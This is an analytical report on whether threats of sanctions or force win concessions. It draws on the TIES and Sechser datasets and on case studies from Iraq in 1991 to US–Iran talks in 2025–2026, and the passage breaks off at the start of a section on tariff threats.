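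A third party can hold the money or supervise the exchange, but this works only if it can resist pressure from the sender. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees. The money went to Qatar as guarantor, and Iran freed the detainees. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel in October, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had received any of it.

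Secrecy and shared intelligence helped Britain and the United States reach a deal with Libya. They kept away officials who might have wrecked it, and shared with the Libyans what they already knew about the nuclear programme. Qaddafi could then admit to the programme with less fear that doing so would bring new demands. Eight years later, British and American air power helped rebels overthrow him, which probably made later promises of this kind harder to believe.

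Legislative approval can make sanctions relief more durable, because a law is harder for a later president to undo than an executive order. But it takes time, and it gives opponents of the deal a chance to add conditions or reject it. An executive that can waive sanctions on its own can deliver relief quickly, but its successor can withdraw it just as quickly, as the United States did when it left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Pauly thinks targets care more about whether they will get relief at all than about how long it will last. If so, a prompt waiver may persuade a target more than a law that might never pass.

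## How often do threats of sanctions or force win concessions?

A target that believes sanctions will follow if it refuses, and won't if it concedes, has good reason to concede before they are imposed. Counts of imposed sanctions miss these cases. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that most successes should come at the threat stage, and that scholars who thought sanctions rarely work had been looking at the failures.

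### Successes that leave no sanctions behind

Suppose senders threaten 100 targets, and 40 of these would rather concede than suffer sanctions. If all 40 believe the threat, they concede at once. The senders impose sanctions on the other 60, and none concedes. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of zero. Now suppose half of the 40 hold out at first because they hope the sender is bluffing. The senders impose sanctions on 80 targets, 20 concede, and the researcher finds a success rate of 25%. In both cases, the senders won 40 concessions from 100 threats.

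For years most statistical work relied on a list of sanctions cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They put the success rate at 34% for 1900 to 1990 and 24% for sanctions imposed after 1973. Robert Pape went through the same cases and accepted only 5% as successes. But Drezner points out that only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and that Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott coded four of those five as complete successes.

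Drezner also compared two counts of Russia's economic coercion in the 1990s. The institute that published the Hufbauer list recorded five cases, all of them sanctions that were imposed, and 40% succeeded. Drezner's own count, which included threats, had 39 cases, and 59% succeeded. The higher rate with threats included is what he expected, although the 40% represents only two successes.

Threats over security often leave no record, because the target wants to hide that it yielded and the sender may want to hide that it backed down. For his main test, Drezner therefore used American sanctions with economic or regulatory aims, such as lowering trade barriers, enforcing labour standards or protecting the environment. Threats of this kind are easier to find. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, the US government investigates a foreign trade practice publicly before it retaliates.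 Drezner found that many cases ended at the threat stage, and that these produced significantly larger concessions than the cases in which the US imposed sanctions.

Some scholars object that disputes over fishing nets are a poor guide to disputes over security, where the stakes are higher and war is possible. Drezner replies that at least six statistical studies had tested whether military threats or military strength help sanctions succeed, and none found that they did. He adds that most of the demands in the Hufbauer list were modest too. This is a fair defence of studying the two kinds of dispute together, but it doesn't show that their success rates are equal, since a government may find it much easier to change a fishing rule than to give up a weapons programme.

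A government also can't use his comparison to estimate how likely its next threat is to work. A case ends at the threat stage because the target concedes, the two sides settle or the sender gives up. If the target refuses and the sender carries out the threat, the case counts as an imposed sanction instead. Finding the success rate of threats requires counting all of them, including those that ended in sanctions.

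### The largest collection of cases

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the 1,412 cases in the TIES dataset. Their team found the cases by searching news archives and newspaper indexes for words such as "sanctions", "tariffs" and "export controls". Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in the other 567.

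The definition of a threat is broad. An official has to raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the behaviour the sender objects to, but doesn't have to name a penalty or a deadline. A bill in the legislature can also count. If a year passes with no news of the threat, the coders treat it as over. Restrictions without a demand don't count, so the US rule on remote access to AI chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen summit, wouldn't qualify.

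Trade disputes make up 48% of the cases. The United States is the main sender in a little over 48% and the most frequent target, with 103 cases. Some cases are nearly identical because threatening several countries creates a separate case for each. After 2000, the United States pressed many governments to exempt Americans from prosecution at the new International Criminal Court, and this campaign produced 71 cases.

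Morgan and colleagues measure success in three ways. They couldn't establish an outcome for 388 cases, some of which were still going on, so they calculate each success rate twice, once counting those cases as failures and once excluding them.

| Definition of success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
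| Coders judged that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |
| Target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |

About a quarter to more than half of attempts succeeded, depending on the definition of success. The loosest definition counts negotiated settlements, even though the sender usually gives something up in them as well. None of the three shows what the target would have done without the pressure.

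### Do threats succeed more often than sanctions?

Of the 576 successes under the loosest definition, 262 came before any sanctions and 314 came after. These can be turned into rates in more than one way. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, report that 74.6% of the TIES cases include a recorded threat, which is about 1,053. That gives three rates, with unknown outcomes counted as failures:

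| Cases counted | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that the sender never carried out | 262 | 567 | 46% |
| Imposed sanctions | 314 | 845 | 37% |
| All recorded threats | 262 | about 1,053 | 25% |

The first row leaves out every threat that the target refused and the sender then carried out, which makes threats look better than sanctions in the second row. The third row includes those threats, and the success rate drops by almost half.

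Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, followed the same threats from one stage to the next, using the strict definition. Targets gave in to 134 (21.4%) of the 625 threats for which TIES had the necessary information. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491 cases, and targets then gave in 93 times (32.6% of the 285).

Drezner was right about the bias, since a researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would miss 134 of the 227 concessions. Over both stages, senders got at least part of what they wanted from 36% of their threats. Morgan (2025) likewise concludes in an encyclopaedia entry, *Sanction threats*, that sanctions look much more useful once threats are included. But threats alone still failed about four times in five, and sanctions imposed after a failed threat succeeded more often than threats did.

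A simple selection effect wouldn't produce that last result, because the targets most willing to yield should already have done so. Some targets may have doubted that the sender would act and changed their minds when it did. Senders may also have carried out mainly the threats they expected to work.

These figures also give a rough idea of *p*, the chance that a penalty follows refusal. Senders imposed sanctions in 58% of the cases where the target hadn't given in. Some of the rest ended in a negotiated settlement, so the chance after an outright refusal was probably somewhat higher. A target that went only by this record would have good reason to take a threat seriously, but also some reason to hope it was a bluff.

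### What makes a threat more likely to work

Researchers have proposed many explanations for success, and their statistical results often contradict each other. One reason is that a factor can look important in one model but not after researchers add or remove other factors. To address this, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, ran a model for every possible combination of 18 factors, 262,143 in all. They used an earlier version of TIES that covers 1971 to 2000 and counted negotiated settlements as successes.

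Major or severe economic costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution both predicted success at every stage. Several other factors had estimates in a consistent direction but were statistically significant in only about half of the models, and these are marked "weaker" in the table.

| Factor | Threats | Imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Major or severe cost to the target | More success | More success |
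| International institution involved | More success | More success |
| United States is the sender | More success (weaker) | No clear effect |
| Penalty restricts exports to the target | Less success (weaker) | No clear effect |
| Penalty is financial | Less success (weaker) | More success (weaker) |
| Several issues at once | Less success (weaker) | More success (weaker) |
| Target depends on trade with the sender | No clear effect | More success (weaker) |

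The concession condition predicts the effect of cost, since a larger *c* makes refusal more expensive. Institutions may help by making sanctions harder to evade and, much as a mediator can, by lowering *h*. In the full TIES data, multilateral efforts succeeded 51% of the time and unilateral ones 31%, but the number of senders had no consistent effect in the models of Bapat and colleagues, so having several senders isn't enough by itself.

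The result for multiple issues fits Pauly's argument that a target has little reason to concede on one demand if the penalty also depends on others. That argument doesn't obviously explain why imposed sanctions do better with several issues. Bapat and colleagues also found that threats succeeded more often when the sender offered an inducement, which would support the case for pairing threats with assurances. However, when Morgan and colleagues released the updated data, they warned that their coders hadn't looked for inducements in cases that never reached sanctions.

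Walentek and colleagues tested three explanations for why threats succeed: the expected cost to the target, the target's uncertainty about the sender, and the sender's public commitment. For expected cost, they used ratings of minor, major or severe that TIES coders had assigned from news reports at the time. They measured uncertainty by the number of alliance steps between the two governments, assuming that close diplomatic partners can read each other better. Direct allies were one step apart, governments linked through a shared ally were two steps apart, and so on. They measured public commitment by how democratic the sender was, because audience costs should be higher in democracies.

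Only cost predicted whether a threat succeeded. Alliances and democracy made no detectable difference. Each step up in cost, for example from minor to major, multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9, which would raise a 30% chance to about 72%. The true multiple could plausibly be as low as 3 or as high as 12, but even 3 is a large effect.

Walentek and colleagues found that threats did better than imposed sanctions when the sender was a democracy or a close ally of the target. They read the result for democracies as support for audience costs. But their threat group contains only threats that the sender never carried out, and this alone could produce that result.

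The finding may show that democracies carry out more of their threats, without showing that targets concede to them more often. For example, two senders could each make 100 threats and win 30 concessions. If the first drops 50 of its other 70 threats and imposes sanctions in 20 cases, its success rate among cases that ended without sanctions is 38% (30 of 80). If the second drops only 10 and imposes sanctions in 60 cases, perhaps because its voters dislike empty threats, its rate is 75% (30 of 40).

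Morgan and Kobayashi avoid this problem because they start from all threats, but their results fit bargaining theory poorly. They tested predictions from a model in which a weak target sometimes refuses in the hope that the sender will back down. In that model, threats should work better when the sender cares more about the issue and when sanctions would cost it less. In their simplest estimates, a threat over an ordinary issue succeeded about 23% of the time if sanctions would be cheap for the sender and about 8% if they would be expensive, as expected. The effect of cost was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for other factors.

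The prediction that threats succeed more often when the sender cares more about the issue failed. Threats over the issues that should matter most to senders, such as military action and territory, succeeded less often. Morgan and Kobayashi count this against the theory, but every issue they list as mattering most to senders is also on their list for targets, so the result may only show that targets resist when *v* is high. Bapat and colleagues, who used a broader list of important issues, report that threats over such issues were more successful, so the evidence is unsettled.

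Senders also behaved differently from the model, which predicts that when a target defies a threat of sanctions that would hurt it badly, the sender will infer that the target is unusually determined and become less willing to impose them. Senders were actually more likely to impose sanctions when the expected cost to the target was high. Morgan and Kobayashi conclude that the two governments may pay much less attention to each other than bargaining theory assumes.

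They suggest that the theory is wrong about the costs of sanctions. Companies find new suppliers, new customers or ways around the law, so most of the damage may come during a short period of adjustment. Once a company has paid to adjust, lifting the sanctions may save it very little, and going back to the old supplier could even raise its costs. If this is right, a sender has most of its leverage before it imposes sanctions or soon afterwards. They didn't test this idea, but propose it for future research.

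One of their control variables was whether the sender stated clearly what the target had to change. They estimate that a clear demand would raise a 10% chance of success to about 32%. This counts against Schelling's occasional advice to leave demands vague so that the target can save face. But clear demands may also tend to be smaller, which would explain part of the difference.

All these studies use TIES data, and Morgan co-wrote most of them, so their agreement that cost matters is less independent than it looks. An error in how the coders judged expected costs would affect every result.

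### Threats of force

The closest equivalent to TIES for military threats is Sechser's collection of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. His definition is much narrower than TIES's, because the demand has to be explicit and the threat has to be military. He excludes threats between countries already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He includes threats that turned out to be bluffs, because the target couldn't have known this at the time.

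As in TIES, the counting rules affect how much weight a dispute gets. The Soviet threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis counts as two cases because it had two targets. A long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts as one because Japan backed them all with a single threat.

Older datasets of international crises are less suitable because, as *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* argues, the outcomes they record don't properly measure whether a threat worked. For example, a country can come out of a crisis ahead because it won a battle, even though the target ignored its threat.

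Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. They expect nuclear weapons to help mainly when the sender could do much more damage than the target, and the target hadn't taken this into account before the crisis. The rate is higher than the 21% for sanctions threats, but this doesn't show that nuclear threats work better, because the demands, targets and definitions of success differ.

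### What the counts leave out

Almost all the sanctions threats in these studies were public, because the coders found them in the news. Senders imposed sanctions without any recorded threat in roughly 360 of the 845 TIES cases. Morgan and Kobayashi think officials probably did make threats in many of these cases, either in private or in statements the coders missed. Private threats that succeeded are even harder to find, since they leave no sanctions to report. So these studies can't show whether a threat works better in public or in private. The missing private threats could also bias the success rate in either direction, because they include both threats that worked and threats that senders quietly dropped.

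Sechser's collection includes some private threats, such as the most explicit American threat in the Cuban missile crisis, which Attorney General Robert Kennedy delivered in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* should miss fewer private threats because it uses archives instead of news reports, but it covers only military threats and mobilizations by American presidents.

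Senders also choose whom to threaten and when. Success rates will overstate what a threat would achieve elsewhere if senders mostly threaten targets that look ready to yield, and understate it if they threaten only after quiet diplomacy has failed. Morgan and Kobayashi tried to correct for this by modelling which pairs of countries produced a threat in a given year, out of nearly 850,000 possibilities, and their main results barely changed. But their correction assumes, implausibly, among other things, that an ongoing military dispute makes a threat of sanctions more likely without affecting whether the target gives in.

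The data are also old, since the latest version on the TIES project's website ends in 2005. Morgan and colleagues had planned to continue to 2010, but information on recent cases was patchy and many disputes hadn't ended. The figures therefore provide no direct evidence about tariff threats since 2025 or export controls on AI chips.

Neither TIES nor Sechser's dataset shows whether a threat works better just before talks. TIES records when a case began and ended and when the sender imposed sanctions, but not whether negotiations were planned or under way. Sechser's dataset records only the year of each threat, so it can't show whether a threat came a week before a summit or a month after. A researcher could match the TIES dates to a calendar of summits. But governments sometimes arrange talks because of a threat, and sometimes make a threat because talks are coming up, so a simple comparison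 would mix the two kinds of case.

A case from 1991 shows how much judgement the coding would need. Before the Madrid peace conference, the United States used Israel's need for American financial support as leverage over Yitzhak Shamir's government. In EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner says the United States demanded that Israel attend the conference, which it did. Walentek and colleagues say the demand was a freeze on building settlements in the occupied territories, that Israel eventually conceded, and that the concession contributed to Shamir's defeat at the next election. Depending on the account, the threat won either a reluctant government's attendance or a concession on policy.

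## What did military threats issued before talks produce?

Unlike the statistics, case histories show whether a threat came before talks and what each side said when they met. They can also help show whether the sender asked for too much, offered too little in return or failed to frighten the other side.

### From ultimatum to gradual pressure

The political scientist Alexander George developed the best-known framework for comparing such histories. George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, compared seven American attempts, from the pressure on Japan in 1941 to the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. They distinguished four forms:

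- In a full ultimatum, the demand, the deadline and the penalty are all explicit.
- In a tacit ultimatum, the sender conveys the same urgency without stating a date, for instance by moving troops.
- In a "gradual turning of the screw", the sender warns that it will increase the pressure in steps, but sets no deadline.
- In the "try-and-see" approach, the sender makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits for a reaction before deciding on another.

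The form of the threat didn't determine the result. The United States used some kind of ultimatum in four of the seven cases. It got what it wanted over Laos in 1961–62 and Cuba in 1962, but failed with Japan and Iraq. In both successes, President Kennedy limited his demand and offered something in return. In Cuba, he demanded the removal of the missiles but not of Fidel Castro.

The Japanese case shows that measures imposed during talks can backfire. American leaders had put off an oil embargo because they expected it to provoke Japan. In July 1941 Dean Acheson, a mid-level official, refused Japan the licences it needed to buy oil, and President Roosevelt let the refusal stand. Japan was running out of fuel, so the embargo amounted to a tacit ultimatum. The United States also wanted Japan to leave China, and Japan's leaders chose a war they knew was very risky.

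George and Simons identify four ways an ultimatum can go wrong. The target may think the threat is a bluff, refuse because accepting would be humiliating, or believe the threat and attack first. It may also accept only part of the demand, which weakens the pressure and leaves the sender to decide whether to settle for less.

George and Simons also list eight conditions that favour success. The sender should have a clear objective, strong motivation, strong leadership and enough support at home and abroad. The target should believe that the sender cares more about the issue than it does, that it has to respond quickly, and that refusal will bring an escalation it can't accept. The terms of settlement should be precise. They consider the target's three beliefs and the precise terms especially important. Only Laos and Cuba met all four, and no other case clearly met more than one.

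Much of this fits the concession condition. Fear of escalation corresponds to *p* × *c*. Precise terms reduce *q* and *f* because the target knows what will end the pressure and the sender can less easily ask for more. Publicity is not on the list, though humiliation (*h*) is among the risks.

George and Simons drew the conditions from the same seven cases, so the good fit doesn't test them. It's also easy to conclude after a failure that the target must not have been frightened enough. George warned against such explanations, which are circular without evidence of what the target thought.

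### Four threats compared

The table compares four cases, and two periods of the dispute with Iran, on the same points.

| Case | Demand | Deadline | What was public | Assurance | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Leave Kuwait completely | 15 January | Demand, date and threat of war | Iraq's army would escape destruction | Attended, but didn't concede |
| Haiti, 1994 | Military rulers must give up power | No public date | Demand and threat of invasion | Amnesty and time to leave | Attended, conceded, signed and complied |
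| Kosovo, 1999 | Accept self-government under NATO troops | Several, with extensions | Threat of air strikes | No secession for now, but a review after three years | Albanians signed, Serbia refused |
| North Korea, 2017–19 | Give up nuclear weapons | None | Threats of destruction | Unspecified security guarantees | Attended, signed a vague text and kept its weapons |
| Iran, 2013–15 | Limit enrichment and accept inspections | Several, with extensions | Sanctions, but not the early talks | Sanctions relief in stages | Attended, conceded, signed and complied |
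| Iran, 2025–26 | End enrichment, and at times much more | Two months in 2025 | Threats and military build-up | Sanctions relief, but no reliable promise against attack | Attended, offered part, signed an interim deal that collapsed |

**Iraq.** After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council gradually tightened sanctions. In late November it authorized force if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January. President George H. W. Bush had moved from sanctions to the threat of war partly because he doubted that his coalition would hold together long enough for sanctions to work.

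On 9 January Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva for more than six hours. Baker brought a letter in which Bush told Saddam Hussein that Iraq's military would escape destruction if Iraq complied fully. Aziz read it and refused to take it, objecting to its language. The coalition began bombing on 17 January.

Washington did not want a compromise, although many governments that make threats would have counted a partial concession as progress. Officials had worried at first that Saddam would think they were bluffing. As the date approached, they worried that he would withdraw from only part of Kuwait, a possibility journalists called the administration's "nightmare scenario".

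George and Simons think Saddam probably refused the ultimatum in part because accepting it would have been humiliating and politically damaging. If so, making the ultimatum public contributed to his refusal. But he also seems to have expected Arab politics to break up the coalition, and to have underestimated what a ground war would do to his army. In that case, he would probably have refused a private demand too. In mid-February, after four weeks of bombing, Iraq offered to withdraw, with conditions that the coalition rejected. Yielding was still about as humiliating by then, so the offer suggests that Saddam had misjudged how much damage refusing would bring.

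**Haiti.** The Haitian army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991. Its commander, Raoul Cédras, agreed in 1993 to let him return, then broke the agreement. That October an American ship carrying military trainers turned back when a hostile crowd met it at the dock, which gave Haiti's rulers some reason to doubt American threats. On 15 September 1994 President Bill Clinton told them on television to leave or be forced out, but they stayed in power.

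Former president Jimmy Carter arrived two days later with Senator Sam Nunn and retired general Colin Powell. On 18 September, while they were still negotiating, General Philippe Biamby brought news that American paratroopers were preparing to take off. He suspected a trick, and the talks nearly collapsed. Émile Jonassaint, whom the army had installed as president, then accepted the terms, and Clinton recalled aircraft that were already on their way. Cédras resigned on 10 October and Aristide returned five days later.

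George and Simons thought demanding a change of government was the most ambitious use of coercive diplomacy, and their one example, Nicaragua in the 1980s, had an ambiguous result. Haiti was easier because the sender threatened to invade. A government threatened with sanctions or bombing can refuse and still hope to keep what it is defending. Haiti's small army couldn't have stopped the invasion, so Cédras was going to lose power whatever he did. He gave up very little by conceding, so *v* was close to zero.

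Carter's terms gave the generals an amnesty and almost four weeks to step down, which probably made it easier for them to accept a defeat that the aircraft had made certain. The 1993 agreement had also included an amnesty, but Cédras ignored that agreement when no troops were coming. Clinton's speech had not persuaded them to leave either, which fits Katagiri and Min's finding that actions alarmed the White House more than words.

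In early 1999 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia. On 30 January NATO authorized its secretary general to order air strikes, and a week later talks opened at Rambouillet, near Paris. If the Kosovo Albanians signed and Serbia refused, NATO would bomb Serbia. If both sides refused, the Albanians couldn't count on NATO's help.

The Albanians hesitated because the text promised self-government but not independence. The threat, which was supposed to help them, led them to sign in Paris on 18 March, but Serbia still refused. The Albanians' signature cleared the way for NATO to carry out the threat against Serbia, and it began a bombing campaign on 24 March that lasted 78 days.

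The Serbian and Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, had reason to think that he would eventually lose Kosovo if he signed. The text would have put a NATO force there and called for an international meeting after three years to settle the province's future. An annex would also have given NATO troops free passage throughout Yugoslavia. By most accounts, the Serbian delegation said little about the annex and objected mainly to having NATO troops in Kosovo at all, so Henry Kissinger may have gone too far when he later called the text a provocation and an excuse to start bombing.

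NATO had also threatened air strikes in October 1998, and Milošević had then agreed to withdraw some forces and accept unarmed observers. He yielded that time but refused the next. The size of the demand explains the difference better than publicity does, since both threats were public.

Milošević may also have expected the bombing to be short. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for only four days in December 1998, and he may have hoped that NATO would split or that Russia would help him. In June 1999 he accepted a settlement that dropped NATO's demand for free passage through Serbia and put Kosovo under UN administration. By then the bombing had done far more damage than he had probably expected, and Russia was pressing him to settle. The damage and the better terms both made conceding more attractive.

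**North Korea.** In August 2017 President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and in September he told the UN that the United States might have to totally destroy it. He set no deadline. Kim Jong Un tested another intercontinental missile in November and declared his nuclear force complete. In early 2018 he turned to diplomacy, starting with South Korea.

The US national security adviser, John Bolton, then suggested Libya as a model for disarmament. This offered North Korea little assurance, because Qaddafi had been overthrown and killed years after giving up his nuclear program. North Korean officials reacted angrily, and Trump briefly cancelled the summit.

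The two leaders met in Singapore on 12 June 2018 and signed a statement. Kim committed to work toward "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" and Trump promised security guarantees, but the statement defined neither. North Korea had already announced a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests, and Trump suspended some military exercises with South Korea. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, in return for relief from most of the UN sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted him to give up much more, and they left without an agreement.

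Kim kept testing weapons while Trump's threats were most severe, and became interested in talks after he had shown that he could probably reach the United States with a missile. He then had less need to keep testing, and a summit with an American president was valuable to him in itself. This casts doubt on the claim by Trump's supporters that his threats brought Kim into talks. At Hanoi, Kim asked mainly for sanctions relief, which suggests that he was more concerned about sanctions than about an American attack. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a leader may play down his fear of attack in negotiations.

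### Iran before the 2015 agreement

Iran allows a comparison between two periods of the same dispute, though much else changed between them. American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012, and the talks became more serious after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013. Neither side had to defend an opening offer in public, but the pressure on Iran was public. Sanctions had cut its oil exports by more than half, and American officials often said that all options were on the table.

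In November 2013 Iran and six world powers reached an interim deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for modest sanctions relief. The next month a group of senators introduced a bill that threatened further sanctions if Iran broke the deal or the talks failed. They argued that the threat would strengthen the American position. The Obama administration threatened to veto the bill, and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that new sanctions would kill the deal even if they took effect later. The bill never became law.

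Because the bill failed, we don't know whether Zarif meant what he said. It may even have helped by showing Iran what could follow if the talks collapsed. But enacting it would have created the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes.

The final agreement came in July 2015, and inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying. Secrecy had helped to start the process, but by 2015 the talks were public and had missed several deadlines. The United States had also dropped its long-standing demand that Iran stop enriching uranium, and accepted enrichment up to 3.67%, enough for power plants. That concession may explain the agreement better than either the sanctions or the secrecy.

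### From a deadline to war

Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In February 2025 he restored his policy of "maximum pressure", but said he hoped for a new deal. A chronology published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) records what happened next. On 7 February, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that negotiations with Washington were "not intelligent, wise or honorable". He said Iran had made concessions before and the other side had destroyed the agreement. A month later Trump revealed that he had written to Khamenei. The letter reportedly gave Iran two months to reach a deal.

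By the end of March Iran had agreed to indirect talks. Khamenei reportedly changed his mind after advisers warned that war and the deepening economic crisis could bring down the government. If this is accurate, the threat helped bring Iran to talks that Khamenei had publicly ruled out.

The threat did much less to produce an agreement. Talks opened in Oman on 12 April 2025. Two days later the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran could enrich uranium up to 3.67%, and the next day he said it had to stop enriching altogether. On 1 May Trump threatened to bar anyone who bought Iranian oil from doing business with the United States. Iran announced the same day that the next round was postponed. It cited logistics, while a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "provocative statements" by American officials.

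After five rounds of talks between the United States and Iran, Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round was due. Trump noted that it was day 61, one day past his 60-day ultimatum. American aircraft and a submarine then struck three nuclear sites. The attacks should have removed any doubt about *p*, but they also raised *q*, since Iran had been attacked while still negotiating. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that before returning to talks, Iran would have to make sure the United States would not attack again during them.

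A target that tries to save face can also lose an offer. At the end of that war, Khamenei declared victory on television, as leaders often do after a setback. Trump said he had been working on sanctions relief and "immediately dropped" it because of the speech. Araghchi replied that Iranians "do not take kindly to threats and insults".

Talks resumed in Oman on 6 February 2026, after Iran had killed thousands of protesters and Trump had sent an aircraft carrier to the region. The head of US forces in the Middle East attended in dress uniform. KIOS's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026) quotes Araghchi as saying that "refraining from threats and pressure" was a prerequisite for dialogue, although he had just taken part in talks that didn't meet this condition. Ebrahim and Salem's *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm* (2026)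 reports that Trump thought Iran wanted a deal "very badly" and said that a "big fleet" was on its way.

By late February the United States had gathered its largest force of warships and aircraft in the region in decades, according to the Associated Press' *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*, Witkoff said Trump was curious why Iran had not "capitulated", and Araghchi answered, "Because we are Iranian." The report also says Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest. In return it wanted sanctions lifted and its right to peaceful enrichment recognized.

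Iran may have been softening its position under pressure, but it was not ready to say so publicly. On 26 February, shortly before a round of talks in Geneva ended, Iranian state television reported that Tehran refused to send uranium abroad. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports that Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, spoke of "significant progress" and that the two sides planned technical talks for the following week. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei.

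An agreement may have been out of reach. Trump wanted Iran to end enrichment and cut back its missiles and its support for armed groups, while Iran insisted on keeping enrichment and discussing only the nuclear issue. But American negotiators may also have misread what Iran was offering. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Witkoff lacked the necessary technical knowledge and mischaracterized Iran's positions, which probably helped convince Trump that Iran wasn't serious. The association favours negotiated arms control, but its analysis draws on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings. If the analysis is right, Iran may have offered a concession under threat that failed to produce an agreement because American negotiators didn't recognize it.

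### Talks after the war began

During the war, Iran gained a threat of its own by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and later set terms for reopening it. A ceasefire began in April, but talks in Islamabad failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that extended the ceasefire for 60 days, provided for reopening the strait and eased some sanctions, according to Outlook India's *US-Iran interim deal faces first test after Switzerland peace talks postponed* (2026).

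The two governments described their commitments differently after the first talks in Switzerland, according to The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Vice President JD Vance announced that nuclear inspectors would return, while Iran said it would cooperate only under existing rules and its own laws. The United States linked the release of Iranian money to future commitments, but Iran said some had already been released. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

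By the autumn each side wanted the other to move first. On 10 November Araghchi repeated an offer to reopen the strait within two days if Washington ended the war on all fronts, lifted the blockade and released Iranian assets. Trump had just said he wasn't immediately considering further strikes, but he kept the blockade, according to Libnanews' *Ormuz*. Lifting one restriction in exchange for partly lifting the other might have reduced the risk for both sides, but neither had publicly agreed to such an exchange.

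Vance had also written to Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. Rezaei called the proposal a sign of Iran's "strength and victory", and Araghchi said he saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". On 12 November Trump said the United States didn't need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption at home. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) described Trump as unlikely to focus on an agreement or escalate the war.

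Both governments still said they were open to a deal. On 21 November Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and the war resumed, the Greek news site Enikos reported in *Ιράν* (2026). He wanted guarantees against another war and said enriched uranium had to stay in Iran. Five days later Trump told American troops that he was giving Iran "every chance to make a deal", then named a nuclear site he would bomb if strikes resumed. Araghchi said the same day that Iran's position was unchanged, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. In early December there was no agreement, and inspectors still couldn't account for Iran's enriched uranium.

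It is unclear whether the war hardened Iran's position. In February, private sources said Iran was considering sending uranium abroad, but it was publicly rejecting the idea even then. Its private position in November may also have been softer than its public one.

The contrast with 2013–15 doesn't prove that quiet talks work and public deadlines fail. In the later period, Washington demanded much more, Israel was ready to attack, and Iran had already seen the United States abandon one agreement. That earlier deal, which began with secret talks, gave Iran sanctions relief for less than three years, and its collapse made later American promises harder to believe.

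### Why famous cases mislead

People remember threats that led to war or a dramatic summit. Of the cases George and Simons studied, the American failure in Vietnam is far better known than the success in Laos four years earlier, because the threats over Laos did not lead to war.

Public threats that work can still be forgotten. In October 1998 Turkey threatened Syria with military action for sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish armed group. Syria expelled him within days and signed an agreement to stop supporting the group, after Egypt and Iran mediated. Few people outside the region remember this threat, though it came in the same month as NATO's threat over Kosovo.

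Secret threats and secret talks leave even less of a record. The public learned about the Oman channel soon after it produced an agreement. If it had failed early, the two governments might have kept it secret for decades.

Famous cases also tend to be hard ones, because no ultimatum is needed when a target would yield to milder pressure. The United States threatened to invade Haiti after three years of sanctions and a broken agreement, and the UN set its deadline for Iraq after months of sanctions.

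Threats may therefore look more effective in a wider count. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) presents a book with a new dataset of ultimatums that challenges the view that they are necessarily risky. Peter Viggo Jakobsen of the Royal Danish Defence College says the book shows that ultimatums succeed far more often than people commonly believe, but he says this in an endorsement, which is weak evidence.

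## What have tariff threats before trade talks produced since 2025?

Donald Trump has made dozens of public tariff threats in his second term. He usually named a rate and a date, and he made many of the threats shortly before or during trade talks. The table lists five.

| Target | Demand | Penalty threatened | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
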